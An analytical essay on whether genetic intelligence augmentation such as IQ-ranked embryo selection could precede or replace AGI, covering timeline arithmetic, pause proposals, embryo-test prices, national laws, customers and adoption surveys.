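A 3% annual chance of AGI gives even odds of it arriving by about 2049, which is close to the LEAP panel's median. Annual chances of 5% and 10% give even odds by about 2040 and 2033. Hassabis expects AGI sooner than any of these dates. Treating the middle of his range as a median would imply an annual chance of about 24%, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of 25 years without AGI.

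### What ten years would be worth

TsviBT concedes that genetic methods would be "almost totally useless" if AGI came within 15 years. He argues that speeding them up is worthwhile anyway. Suppose that enhanced people would make the world safe in year 50, and that extra effort now brings this forward to year 40. The effort makes a difference if AGI would have arrived between those years, so its value is

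**(1 − *h*)⁴⁰ − (1 − *h*)⁵⁰**

With a hazard rate of 5%, this is 12.9% minus 7.7%, or about 5 percentage points less existential risk. With a rate of 10%, it is 1.5% minus 0.5%, or about 1 point. Lowering the chance that everyone dies by one point would save about 80 million lives in expectation, counting only people now alive.

The arithmetic is right, but the inputs are favourable. In the model from *The benefit of intervening sooner*, year 40 is the average finishing date only if the method exists today. *The benefit of intervening sooner* gives more modest figures for later starts. At a 5% hazard, having the method in five years instead of ten adds 2.3 points, and having it in ten instead of fifteen adds 1.8. If the method is ready in ten years, the model implies that the enhanced people would finish before AGI about 8% of the time.

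All these figures assume that the plan succeeds if it has enough time, and that AGI would otherwise certainly be catastrophic. The post says that readers should scale the results down to account for doubt about both assumptions. If someone gives even odds to the method working, to enhanced people solving the problem, and to AGI being catastrophic without them, the 5-point gain falls to about 0.6 points. The post also acknowledges that speeding up the plan by five or ten years may not be plausible. If a large grant moved success from year 50 to year 48, the gain at a 5% hazard would be 0.8 points before those reductions and 0.1 after.

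Assuming a constant hazard could bias the result in either direction. For someone who is 80% sure of AGI within 15 years, a constant hazard means that moving successful augmentation from year 50 to year 40 raises the chance that it precedes AGI by about 0.9 percentage points. But 15 years without AGI would suggest that current methods had stalled. If the hazard were 2% a year from then on, the same change would add 2.2 points. If the hazard instead rose as computers became cheaper, the gain would be smaller than under a constant hazard.

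So under reasonable assumptions, the benefit of a serious effort could range from a tenth of a point or less to a few points. This supports spending some money on augmentation even if it will probably arrive too late, and TsviBT's argument about funding requires only that. He contrasts being the 3,000th person to work on AI safety with being the third to work on accelerating augmentation. One of his critics also thought augmentation could make sense as a hedge, though not as a main strategy.

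Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* somewhat supports planning for a later AGI, because governments and companies would have had time to get used to AI by then. But even in its "long timelines" scenario, developers fully automate AI research by the end of 2045, when a child born in 2036 would be nine.

### A pause long enough to matter

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect augmentation to outpace AI development. They write that making people smarter than Einstein is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032, and that it can't be pursued alongside AI development. They want governments to shut down the frontier AI companies first, which might give a large number of enhanced researchers the years or decades they would need. They suggest several uses for that time and consider augmentation the most promising, but they ask people who dislike the idea to support the shutdown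 anyway.

TsviBT also prioritizes a pause, but he argues that the danger would return when the pause broke down if nobody had used the time to find a lasting solution. He adds that if there is only one such solution, finishing it a year sooner is worth exactly as much as extending the pause by a year.

The pause he needs is much longer than the ones under discussion. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, sought an extra year or two in September 2026, when he called on AI companies to pace their progress. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, a two-year delay would raise the chance that a 40-year plan finishes first from 12.9% to 14.2%. A year or two might be very useful for testing AI systems and improving safeguards, but it would barely help augmentation. If Hassabis is right about AGI arriving in 2029, a pause would have to last about 30 years just for children born in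 2036 to become researchers. It would have to last about ten years if the LEAP panel's date is right.

Almost 40% of the researchers in the Cybernews survey thought developers should slow work on the most advanced AI. Stopping for a generation would go much further, and would probably get harder to enforce. As chips improved and knowledge of how to build AI spread, violating it would take fewer people and less money each year.

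A long pause also carries risks. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delaying superintelligence tends to reduce total existential risk only if the risk from AI is high compared with all the other risks. Suppose, purely for illustration, that those other risks come to 0.1% a year and that a superintelligence would remove them. A 30-year delay would then add about 3 percentage points of risk. Someone who thinks AGI would almost certainly kill everyone should readily accept the delay, but someone who puts the danger at 5% should accept it only if it would remove more than half of that danger.

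The paper also warns of war and of a hardware overhang, a stock of computing power that builds up during a delay and lets AI advance suddenly afterwards. It lists cognitive enhancement as one thing that could make AI less dangerous by the time it arrives. A pause that produced enhanced researchers would therefore be more useful than one that did not, but only if it lasted long enough for them to do their work.

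### Help from AI

AI might speed up augmentation. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to stop general AI systems, suggest that AI carefully targeted at biotechnology could help. Such an AI might find causal genetic variants or work out how to grow eggs from stem cells, but it could not shorten childhood. If it cut the time to the first births from ten years to two, enhanced people would be working in 27 years instead of 35. If AGI had a 5% chance of arriving each year, the chance that enhanced people would be working before it arrived would rise from 17% to 25%.

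Even that is probably too generous, because it treats the hazard as fixed. AI that could compress ten years of difficult biology into two would be strong evidence that AGI was close. The same improvement that sped up the biologists' work would leave them less time before AGI, unless governments allowed biological AI systems but stopped general ones.

A successful treatment for adults could do more, since it might help scientists who are already trained. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even if AI-designed medicine raised adults well beyond Einstein's level, those people probably couldn't solve alignment and build a safe superintelligence quickly enough to win an arms race. They may be too pessimistic. If the remaining problems are easier than they believe, a few years of much better research could matter. But that would require an adult treatment with large effects, and none is in sight.

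A commenter on *New cause area* suggested the opposite order: building a safe superintelligence first, then using it to develop augmentation. This is probably the quickest way to get strong augmentation if the first step goes well. But it defeats the purpose of putting augmentation first, which is to have enhanced people work out how to make superintelligence safe.

### Enough geniuses to make AGI unnecessary

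The argument that augmentation could replace AGI starts from the benefits people expect from AGI. TsviBT lists faster science, cures for diseases, longer lives, abundant energy, cheap housing and food, and more art and software. He adds that if millions of human geniuses supplied these, even people who wanted AGI for other reasons would find AGI harder to justify in public. *If Anyone Builds It* similarly asks why anyone would risk humanity for benefits that human brainpower could mostly provide. *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, a forum essay, goes further and recommends that, for at least the next hundred years, people improve human abilities instead of building AIs smarter than themselves.

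Producing millions of geniuses would require a very large programme. About 130 million children are born each year, of whom about 4,000 would be expected to reach an IQ of 160. If 1% of parents used a method that added 45 points, about 200,000 more would reach it each year. At that rate, the first million would be born in about five years and reach adulthood about two decades later. If the first births were in 2036, that would be around 2060, assuming 1% of the world's parents adopted the method immediately.

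In *FAQ*, TsviBT suggests that a credible plan for augmentation would itself weaken the case for AGI, even before any of the children had grown up. This would help most in an argument over banning AGI. Opponents can say that a ban would deprive sick people of cures, and supporters could reply that the cures would come through augmentation instead. But they would come later. Hassabis sees no insurmountable obstacle to curing cancer with AI, and he expects AGI within three years. Patients who believe him have little reason to settle for cures in the 2060s unless they think AGI is very dangerous or care more about later generations than about their own treatment.

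Developers also have motives that abundance would not remove. TsviBT guesses that the effect on them is "presumably not very large", since many want money, power or status and would find another justification. When a critic said that society was unlikely to give up AGI if AGI could produce abundance first, TsviBT replied that he was quite uncertain and hoped somebody would study why developers pursue it. Rivalry makes the problem worse, because plentiful cures and cheap housing at home do little to reassure a government that fears another country's AGI.

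AI is beginning to supply some of these benefits. Current systems solve difficult mathematical problems and write sophisticated code, as Tom's Guide notes, though they still make basic logical mistakes and don't learn continuously from experience. Even older language models, working alone, did well on the written medical cases in Andrew Bean's study. A generation of geniuses in 2060 would be competing with whatever AI exists by then. The argument that augmentation could replace AGI holds only if people forgo the next 30 years of improvement in systems that already match experts at some hard tasks, or if that improvement stops short of AGI.

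### Copying, speed and cost

The essay in favour of improving human abilities concedes that soon after AGI, it would be very cheap to make another copy of a system more capable than any person. A company that had one system as able as the best human mathematician could run 200,000 of them once it had enough chips. Producing 200,000 comparable people would take 200,000 pregnancies and about 20 years. Each copy of the AI would also have everything the original had learned, while each enhanced child would have to learn mathematics from the beginning.

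Digital minds can also run faster, and people can modify them directly. Bostrom argued that the ultimate limits of information processing in machines far exceed those of any biological brain, "however far enhanced". The essay accepts this too, noting that brain volume is hard to increase and that the human gene pool contains a limited number of variants that raise intelligence. Writing new variants that work better than anything evolution produced would be very hard.

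Its author sees the slowness of the human path as an advantage because governments would have time to legislate for each step. Enhanced people would remain expensive to raise and feed, so a person of average intelligence would probably stay employable for a long time. These are serious reasons to prefer a future of enhanced people, and someone who agrees with them might vote for a ban on AGI. But a firm that wanted the most research for its money would still choose AI because it would be cheaper and faster.

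Replacing AGI with augmentation would therefore also require governments to stop AGI, probably for longer than if augmentation only had to come first. A pause to let augmentation come first could end once enhanced researchers had solved alignment, but a prohibition meant to let it replace AGI would have to last as long as people wanted to do without AGI, which under the essay's proposal is at least a century. Augmentation might reduce what people give up under a prohibition and make it more popular, but the prohibition would still be necessary.

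### Bostrom's trade-off

In 2014, Bostrom expected enhancement to bring machine superintelligence sooner, because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science. He rejected the idea that enhancement would let people keep up with machines, though the Survival and Flourishing Fund now hopes for something similar. He still thought enhancement would be beneficial on balance, since more competent people would be in charge of the transition.

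That judgement depends on weighing better decisions against lost time. TsviBT's hazard calculation leaves out the lost time because it assumes that augmentation wouldn't affect when AGI arrives. If enhanced people began work in year 25 and raised the annual chance of AGI arriving from 5% to 7%, the chance of reaching year 40 without AGI would fall from 12.9% to 9.3%. Their extra ability would have to make up for this, either by producing a solution sooner or by making AGI less dangerous when it came.

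Bostrom could accept an earlier transition because he expected that competent people could steer it. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept one only after somebody had solved alignment, so their plan would have to keep the enhanced researchers from building AGI until then. Bostrom also assumed that enhancement would have a head start over AGI. If AGI arrives when Hassabis and Kokotajlo expect, the people already working on it will oversee it.

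## Who gets access first

Embryo selection is already on sale, so its customers are the best evidence of who gets augmentation first. A couple has to be able to pay for it, but they also have to go through IVF, produce several healthy embryos, and find a clinic that can legally transfer the one they choose.

### What a ranked embryo costs

Four American companies account for most of the market. Genomic Prediction and Orchid score embryos only for disease, while Nucleus and Herasight also predict intelligence. GeneSmith's *the practical guide to superbabies 3* (2026) has the most detailed price comparison. GeneSmith, who also co-wrote the proposal for editing adult brains, joined Herasight while drafting the guide. This is a reason to discount his low opinion of Nucleus, though his prices are easier to check.

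IVF is a large part of the bill. Strong Fertility Center's *IVF Costs* lists $9,790 for a first cycle at a university clinic in Rochester, New York, and Duke Health's *Estimating Self-Pay Costs* gives $12,450 to $18,000 in North Carolina. Hormone drugs usually add $4,500 to $6,500. GeneSmith found one low-cost chain where a full round, including drugs and travel, comes to about $15,000. The table adds this $15,000 to each company's price and compares the total with the median US household income, which was $83,730 before tax in 2024, according to the Census Bureau.

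| Service | Price of the test | Predicts IQ? | With one cheap IVF round | Share of median income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genomic Prediction | $3,250 for five embryos | No | $18,250 | 22% |
| Nucleus | about $10,000 | Yes | $25,000 | 30% |
| Orchid | $12,500 for five embryos | No | $27,500 | 33% |
| Herasight, health only | $20,000 for ten embryos | No | $35,000 | 42% |
| Herasight, standard | $50,000 for any number | Yes | $65,000 | 78% |

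Astral Codex Ten reported the Genomic Prediction price in 2025, and Orchid, which also offers loans, lists its price in its *Patient Information*. The Nucleus figure is the least certain because it is what one patient at a Beverly Hills clinic paid, according to CBS News. Herasight's prices may also be changing. Vesti.bg's *В търсене на „перфектното бебе“*, a Bulgarian report from late 2026, gives $25,000 for Herasight's new test for rare harmful mutations on one batch of embryos, and $50,000 for several batches over five years.

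GeneSmith expects most couples in which the woman is between 25 and 35 to need two to four rounds of IVF to get enough embryos. Each round costs $14,000 to $40,000, and GeneSmith puts the usual total at $55,000 to $150,000, which is two-thirds to nearly twice a median household's annual income. Couples already paying for IVF face a much smaller added cost of $10,000 or $50,000 for an IQ ranking.

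Herasight's cheaper product leaves out predictions for IQ, height and attention deficit disorder. One reader of the guide called this a red flag. The company has already read the embryos' DNA, so calculating one more score should cost it almost nothing. The reader accepted that rich people would get new reproductive technology first, but thought companies should not hold back intelligence scores in particular, and suggested giving customers who pay less an older version. The standard product also includes extras such as sequencing of relatives, so the $30,000 difference isn't just for the IQ prediction. Still, Herasight's pricing, rather than the cost of the science, excludes some of the people who can't get that prediction.

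### The customers and their children

No public register counts the children these companies have helped to select, so nobody outside the companies can check how many there are. NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) reports that, by the companies' own count, they have scored thousands of embryos for hundreds of prospective parents, leading to dozens or possibly hundreds of babies. City News Service's *Super babies?*, a Chinese report that relies on The Washington Post, also gives a worldwide total in the hundreds for 2025. If the true number were 500, that would equal about one for every 7,000 babies born in the United States in a year.

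Most of these children were probably not chosen for intelligence. Genomic Prediction had been selling health scores for about six years before Nucleus and Herasight began publicly offering IQ predictions in mid-2025. But The Guardian reported in October 2024 that Heliospect Genomics had already worked with more than a dozen couples and was charging up to $50,000 to rank 100 embryos by traits that included IQ.

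Nucleus publishes larger numbers, but they measure other things. Nucleus Genomics' *Southern California Reproductive Center Joins Nucleus IVF+ Network as Patient Demand Accelerates* (2026) claims a waiting list of more than 3,000 patients and availability at clinics in almost all 50 states. People on the list may not have paid, begun IVF or asked about intelligence. The company's *Nucleus and Legacy Partner to Help Families Decide If IVF is Right* (2026) also says Nucleus has served "thousands of patients" with genetic tests, but Nucleus has sold tests to adults for longer than it has scored embryos.

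City News Service describes the typical parents as technology executives, venture capitalists and entrepreneurs in Silicon Valley. Similarly, GeneSmith says that at least a third of his friends are doing IVF just to get the screening, and that parents compare their embryos' scores at dinner parties in San Francisco. But his friends are not a representative sample of the country, and reporters may find customers in Silicon Valley because they look there. The customers NPR interviewed were more ordinary: a tax accountant in Las Vegas married to a nurse practitioner, and a 30-year-old man in British Columbia. The Las Vegas couple mainly wanted to avoid passing on type 1 diabetes. The Canadian was most worried about Alzheimer's disease, but he and his wife also wanted the smartest children possible.

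The evidence suggests that the first users are generally well-off, well-informed and concentrated in or near the American technology industry. It doesn't show what share of them choose an embryo mainly for its predicted IQ. Nucleus has advertised to a much broader public, with banners in the New York subway that read "IQ is 50% genetic", according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026).

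### IVF, age and ancestry

Few parents use IVF. It accounted for 2.6% of American births in 2023, according to the Society for Assisted Reproductive Technology, and for about 3% in the United Kingdom. The share is around 5% in Israel, 6% in Australia and nearly 12% in Japan, where people have children late and public insurance has covered the treatment since 2022. Other parents would have to use IVF to have their embryos ranked. Each round involves 10 to 12 days of hormone injections, followed by a minor operation. GeneSmith estimates that about 1% of egg collections put the woman in hospital.

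Public money covers part of the cost in some countries. Israel pays for IVF until a woman has two children, up to the age of 45. Germany's public insurers pay half the cost of up to three cycles for married couples within certain age limits. The United Kingdom's National Health Service, whose limits vary by area, funded only about 27% of the country's IVF cycles in 2023. Since January 2026, California has required many large employers' insurance plans to cover up to three egg collections. Most schemes are meant for people who have trouble conceiving, so a fertile couple who wanted IVF only for the ranking would have to pay for the score and usually for the IVF as well.

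A woman's age affects how many embryos a couple can choose from. Jason Franasiak and colleagues examined more than 15,000 embryos in 2014 and found abnormal chromosomes in about a third of those from 35-year-old women and three-quarters of those from 42-year-olds. A woman with eight embryos could expect about five usable ones at 35 but only two at 42. On Nucleus's figures, that lowers the expected gain from 5.4 IQ points to 2.6. Older women also usually start with fewer embryos. Even a senior geneticist at Herasight and his wife had only two viable embryos to choose between, Vesti.bg reports.

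Couples who already need IVF can have their embryos ranked for little extra money, but many of them are older or infertile and have few embryos to rank. Young, fertile couples would gain the most, but they have to pay for all of IVF. Women with the money to plan years ahead can get around this by freezing their eggs, which costs about half as much as freezing embryos.

The product is also worth less to people of non-European ancestry, because the scores predict less well for them. For a couple choosing among five embryos, Herasight's $50,000 test costs about $9,100 per expected IQ point if they are of European descent and about $13,900 if they are African American. The median Black household in the United States had an income of about $56,000 in 2024, less than the $65,000 cost of Herasight's standard test and one cheap round of IVF.

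Some couples who overcome all these obstacles still have trouble finding a clinic. GeneSmith says that some clinics drop patients who mention embryo screening, and that patients usually have to pay $250 to $500 for a consultation to find out whether a clinic will transfer the embryo they choose.

### The law in five countries

The United States has no federal law limiting the traits for which parents may select an embryo. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has generally not reviewed tests that a laboratory designs and runs itself, and in March 2025 a federal court struck down the agency's attempt to start. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine advises doctors against polygenic screening but can't forbid them to offer it. Live Science calls the technology "dangerously underregulated" for this reason. But since 2015 Congress has attached a provision to the annual budget that stops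 the FDA from considering any application to start a pregnancy with a deliberately edited embryo. A company cannot lawfully run a clinical trial without that review. The provision would lapse if Congress failed to renew it.

British law allows clinics to test embryos only for listed purposes, chiefly to avoid serious inherited disease, and the regulator approves each disease individually. Selecting for intelligence is not a listed purpose. Clinics also may not transfer an embryo with altered nuclear DNA, though scientists can edit embryos for research under licence.

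Germany is stricter. Its Embryo Protection Act makes it a crime to test an embryo's genes unless there is a high risk of serious hereditary disease or of a defect likely to cause stillbirth or miscarriage. An ethics committee must approve each case. Altering the DNA of germline cells that are then used for reproduction carries up to five years in prison. The law also discourages doctors from creating more embryos than they intend to transfer, which would leave few to choose from even if ranking them were legal.

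Israel regulates embryo testing mainly through health-ministry rules aimed at medical problems, not through a detailed statute, so the legality of scoring embryos for intelligence is less clear. Parents who want to choose a child's sex for non-medical reasons need permission from a special committee, which suggests that choosing for IQ would not be left entirely to them. A 1999 law banned creating a person from deliberately altered reproductive cells but let the health minister permit exceptions. Parliament passed it as a temporary measure and extended it several times.

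China limits embryo testing to medical purposes, and City News Service reports that ranking embryos by intelligence is not legally available there. After the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies in 2018, a court sentenced him to three years in prison. Since 2021, the criminal code has allowed prison sentences of up to seven years for implanting an edited embryo in serious cases.

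Of these five countries, the one that gives parents the most freedom to select for intelligence also leaves most of them to pay for IVF themselves. Israel does the most to remove the cost of IVF, but a couple there could not assume that a local clinic would act on a ranking of embryos by predicted IQ.

### Travelling, or sending the data

People can avoid a national limit by having IVF in another country. Nucleus Genomics' *Fertility Institute of Hawaii Joins Nucleus IVF+ Network* (2026) says the partnership will reach patients who travel to Honolulu from Japan, Korea, China, Australia and New Zealand. Those patients may travel for many reasons besides genetic selection, and the release does not include how many buy an embryo ranking. Others travel to save money. One reader of GeneSmith's guide froze her eggs at a clinic in Brno, Czech Republic, for under €2,000 and saw a full IVF cycle there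 priced at about €3,300. She didn't know whether the clinic would cooperate with screening.

Sending data abroad is easier than travelling. The chromosome test that many clinics already run reads only a scattering of each embryo's DNA. Herasight found a way to fill in the rest by reading both parents' genomes in long stretches, which shows which variants lie together on each chromosome. The clinic's data are then enough to work out which stretches an embryo inherited from each parent, so the company can calculate a score without sampling the embryo again. In principle, anyone can have their embryos ranked if their clinic runs the standard test, hands over the results and will transfer the embryo they ask for.

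In December 2025 The Guardian reported that patients in Britain were using data-protection law to demand their embryos' raw genetic data and sending it to Herasight in the United States for predictions of IQ, height and health. The regulator says British clinics should not use such scores to choose an embryo, but this is hard to enforce if a patient asks for a particular healthy embryo without explaining why.

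The method works less well where clinics or testing companies refuse to cooperate. GeneSmith says he knows several people in Australia whose testing company won't release their data. He warns that the authorities can stop people from sending their embryos abroad, and advises Australians to have the whole procedure done overseas. In Germany, most embryos have no genetic data to send.

Companies can also expand abroad by offering a more limited service. Nucleus Genomics' *Nucleus Brings Genetic Optimization to India and the Middle East* (2026) announced partnerships with a fertility group in Jordan and with Indira IVF, which has more than 160 clinics in India and performs nearly 42,000 cycles a year. Nucleus promotes the service there as disease screening and says it will omit parts of it in India to comply with national rules. Indian law restricts embryo testing mainly to genetic disease,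 so Indira IVF's clinics should not count as places where parents can select for intelligence.

### Who pays for development

Venture capital pays for most of the companies' work. Nucleus has raised about $32 million from investors including Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, Alexis Ohanian's Seven Seven Six and Samsung Next. Draper Associates, Tim Draper's firm, has backed Herasight. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has invested in Conception, which is trying to make human eggs from blood cells. He also backed the embryo-editing company Preventive, which had raised $30 million by November 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round for human enhancement is small by comparison.

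Public and charitable money paid for much of the science behind these intelligence scores. The UK Biobank, which Nucleus and Herasight both used to test their scores, began with funding from the Wellcome Trust and the British government, and half a million volunteers gave their DNA. British clinics cannot lawfully use the resulting scores to select a child for intelligence, but American clinics can use them for paying customers.

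### States, armed forces and chosen volunteers

No government has announced a programme to select embryos for intelligence. The most persistent rumour of one concerns BGI, a Chinese genomics company that began collecting DNA from about 2,000 people with very high test scores around 2012. The project's documented aim was to find variants linked to intelligence, though the sample was far too small to find many. Some news reports described it as a state plan to engineer genius babies, but no embryo programme is known to have followed. One of BGI's scientific advisers, the physicist Steve Hsu, later co-founded Genomic Prediction in the United States.

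States have also used other means to influence who has children. In 1984 Singapore gave children of university-educated mothers priority in school admissions if the family had at least three children, because its leaders feared that the most educated women were having too few. The policy was so unpopular that the government dropped it the next year.

An army would have to wait about 18 years to benefit from embryo selection, so military research concentrates on adults. The US defence research agency DARPA helped fund Robert Hampson's study of memory implants. In 2017 it began a programme to test whether stimulating nerves could help people learn skills such as foreign languages at least 30% faster. It later funded work on brain interfaces that healthy soldiers could use without surgery. Air forces have given pilots amphetamines or modafinil on long missions, but these drugs mainly keep tired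 people alert.

Claims about secret programmes have much less support. In December 2020 John Ratcliffe, then the US director of national intelligence, wrote that China had experimented on its soldiers in the hope of giving them biologically enhanced capabilities, but he published no evidence. That month, a French military ethics committee openly approved research into enhancing soldiers' physical and mental abilities, within limits meant to protect their free will.

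Research groups might also be the first to use a method that works on adults, since whoever runs an early trial decides which volunteers can join. Medical trials usually begin with patients, and Neuralink's first implants went to people with paralysis. Giving a powerful treatment to alignment researchers in a trial would fit what Yudkowsky and Soares hope for, but no such treatment exists and no group has announced such a trial.

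The closest precedent for a private gatekeeper is the Repository for Germinal Choice, a sperm bank that the businessman Robert Graham opened in California in 1980. He wanted sperm from Nobel laureates and at first offered it only to highly intelligent married women. More than 200 children were born through the bank before it closed in 1999. None had a Nobel laureate for a father, because few laureates would donate and Graham widened his search to younger scientists and other successful men.

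## What would spread access or keep it narrow

The first buyers of embryo selection are few and mostly well-off, but so were the first owners of mobile phones. In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), the standard work on how new things catch on, the sociologist Everett Rogers found that the number of users tends to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly as people copy those they know, and levelling off when few likely users remain. Some curves level off near 100% and others at a few per cent. Rogers argued that an innovation spreads faster if it is clearly better than what people already do, fits their values, is simple, has results that others can see, and can be tried on a small scale.

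Embryo selection does poorly on most of these criteria. IVF is much more trouble than ordinary conception, parents can't try it on a small scale, and nobody could notice a gain of 3 or 5 IQ points in one child. Wide use would therefore probably depend on lower prices, demand for something else that companies sell with it, or government action.

### The case for wide access

The cost of reading a human genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to roughly $500 in 2021, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute. Competition could also lower the price of embryo tests. Nucleus already charges about a fifth of what Herasight does for a package that includes an IQ prediction.

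Disease screening could also extend intelligence scores to people who would never have paid for them. In Warne and Anomaly's *How Much Can Embryo Selection Increase IQ?*, a podcast interview, Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight presents polygenic scores as the next step after the chromosome and single-gene tests that clinics introduced in the 1990s. According to USC Dornsife's *Embryo selection aimed at ensuring health, intelligence of children scrutinized*, one company was already selling predictions of education, income and cognitive ability while several others offered only disease scores. If insurers or health services paid for disease scores, adding an intelligence score would cost a family very little.

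The same link to disease reduces the gain in intelligence. Anomaly, who has a commercial interest in embryo selection, says he knows of no customer who chose on IQ alone. One customer with type 1 diabetes was keen to maximise IQ, but the embryo with the highest predicted IQ also had the highest predicted risk of that disease, so she chose another.

Governments have a reason to help because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, a population's abilities affect its economy and its science. But the return would be slow. Suppose a child gains 3 IQ points, about what a couple with five embryos can expect after allowing for failed transfers. Suppose also that each point raises earnings by 1.5%, within the range economists have used to value the harm from lead poisoning. Someone who would have earned $60,000 a year then earns $2,700 more and pays perhaps $675 of it in tax. Forty years of those payments,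 starting at age 25 and discounted at 3% a year, are worth about $7,500 at birth, less than the $25,000 cost of Nucleus's test and one cheap round of IVF.

A government that already paid for IVF would gain financially if the test cost it less than $7,500. The calculation leaves out wider benefits such as inventions, which might be larger than the tax revenue. Those benefits would also take decades to arrive, and few governments plan that far ahead.

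### The case for narrow access

Cheaper sequencing doesn't make IVF cheaper. If Nucleus gave its test away, the couple's bill would only fall from $25,000 to $15,000. According to a National Academies report, one of the oldest American programmes charged $6,700 for IVF in the late 1980s, when the country had 169 centres. That is roughly $18,000 in today's money, so nearly forty years of growth have not made a cycle much cheaper. Success rates have improved a great deal. In 1986, about 17% of cycles led to a pregnancy, while more than half of egg collections from women under 35 now eventually lead to a birth. This has lowered the cost of having a baby for infertile couples, but a fertile couple who want the test must still pay for an egg collection they would otherwise not need.

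IVF stays expensive because a doctor has to operate on each woman and an embryologist has to look after each batch of embryos. Brain implants have the same problem, since each one needs a surgical team. No laboratory has yet grown usable human eggs from stem cells, but doing so could remove the need for hormone injections and the operation. Meyer, Tan and colleagues (2023) cite an expectation that this will make IVF much cheaper.

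Patents and trade secrets can keep prices high even for the parts that cost little to produce. A patent normally expires after 20 years, but a trade secret can last indefinitely. Herasight has not published how it builds its score, so a competitor has to assemble the data and repeat the work.

Stigma and bans also narrow access, probably more for some people than for others. Couples whose friends already rank their embryos have little stigma to fear. A ban stops people who can't afford to travel or don't know they can send an embryo's data abroad.

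A child gets only the version of the technology available before birth, so as it improves, someone selected in 2026 for a gain of 5 IQ points would fall behind a child selected in 2056 for a gain of 10. But the earlier child can pass on part of her advantage. If she has a child in 2056 with an unselected partner and uses the newer method, that child would inherit 2.5 points on average and gain another 10. If her partner had the same 5-point advantage, their child's total gain would average 15 points. Meyer and colleagues expect gains to build up in families over several generations, much as wealth does.

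### Three precedents

IVF is the closest precedent for embryo selection, which uses the same clinics and procedure. Most Americans opposed IVF in a 1969 Harris poll, as Meyer and colleagues recount, and the American Medical Association wanted research on it halted. In 1974, Congress stopped federal funding for clinical research on embryos, according to The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR?*. Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born in England in July 1978. The following month, Gallup found that 60% of Americans favoured IVF and 28% opposed it, and that 53% would use it if they couldn't have a child otherwise (Kiefer 2003, *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization*). Shulman and Bostrom conclude that people can quickly come to accept a reproductive technology they had opposed before it was available.

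Use of IVF grew much more slowly than approval of it. A little over a million IVF babies had been born worldwide by 2003 and well over ten million by the early 2020s, but IVF still accounted for only 2.6% of American births in 2023. Most couples don't need it. In 1978 Gallup gave people the argument that IVF would let couples have a child when they otherwise could not. That argument doesn't apply to a fertile couple who want a slightly cleverer child. The birth of a healthy baby also settled the main doubt about IVF within days, whereas a healthy baby born after embryo selection would show almost nothing about whether the intelligence score worked.

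Prenatal testing spread much further where governments paid for it. In 2004 Denmark began offering every pregnant woman a free screening test for Down syndrome, and more than nine in ten now accept. Within two years, the number of babies born with the condition fell from about 60 a year to about 30. In the Netherlands, 42% of pregnant women took a newer blood test in the year from April 2017, when they still had to pay €175 for it. In the United States, which has no national programme, Gert de Graaf and colleagues estimated in 2015 that abortions after a diagnosis had lowered the number of babies born with Down syndrome by about 30%.

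Like embryo selection, prenatal testing lets parents act on a prediction about a future child, and the Danish figures show how quickly a whole country can take it up. But prenatal testing detects a definite condition in an existing pregnancy and requires only a scan or a blood sample, whereas embryo selection requires a woman to give up ordinary conception for a small average gain.

Mobile phones show how quickly a product can spread when factories can keep making it more cheaply. Motorola's first handheld phone cost $3,995 in 1984, about $12,000 in today's money. The International Telecommunication Union counted 12 mobile subscriptions per 100 people worldwide in 2000 and about 76 in 2010. About four in five people over ten now own a phone. The software that scores embryos could spread this way, but egg collection could not. Late buyers of phones also catch up completely, usually with a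 better model than the early buyers had, whereas a person born without embryo selection can never get it.

### What people say they would do

In surveys of Americans, support for testing or selecting for intelligence ranges from 13% to 65%, largely because the questions differ. *Consumers' desire towards current and prospective reproductive genetic testing* (Hathaway, Burns and Ostrer, 2009) reported the lowest figure. The highest comes from a study led by Edmond Awad, which the University of Oxford announced in August 2026 in *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits like low IQ*. *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening* (Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues, 2024) and a study by Meyer and colleagues found support between these two figures. *Tests of Embryos OK for Health Purposes* (Johnson, 2005) reported a survey by the Genetics and Public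 Policy Center.

| Survey | Sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson, on a 2004 survey | Americans in general | Support testing embryos to select for intelligence or strength? | 28% did |
| Hathaway and colleagues, 2009 | Users of genetic testing services in New York | Would choose prenatal testing for superior intelligence? | 13% would |
| Meyer and colleagues, January 2022 | 6,823 Americans, about a third of whom got this question | How likely to screen embryos to raise a child's chance of attending a top-100 college from 3% to 5%? | 43% likely on average |
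| Furrer and colleagues, 2024 | 1,427 Americans | Approve of screening embryos for intelligence? | 36.9% approved, 22.6% were uncertain |
| University of Oxford, 2026 | 735 Americans | Would test embryos for low IQ during fertility treatment? | 65% would |

These figures don't show a steady rise in support. The Oxford study asked about avoiding low IQ, while earlier ones asked about seeking high intelligence, and according to the study, the wording may explain much of the difference. Meyer and colleagues asked people to assume that the screening was safe and free and that they were already having IVF, which removes the main practical obstacles. Even so, 38% said they were more likely than not to use it. The average stated likelihood was higher among people under 35 (48%) and among graduates (48%, compared with 40% for non-graduates). If graduates can also afford screening more easily, early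 use would be concentrated in their families.

The experiment also tested how far people would copy others. Half the participants read that nine in ten people in their situation used the service, and the rest read that one in ten did. The higher figure raised participants' stated likelihood of using it by only 5 percentage points. Seeing friends use it might be more persuasive than reading a number, but an effect this small would not turn a small minority of users into a majority.

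Interest in polygenic screening falls sharply when people would have to undergo IVF or pay for it. Furrer and colleagues found that 82% of people would be at least slightly interested in screening if they were already having IVF, but only 30% would probably or definitely consider having IVF to get it. Those interested would pay a median of $1,000 for the screening if someone else paid for the IVF, which is a tenth of Nucleus's price and a fiftieth of Herasight's.

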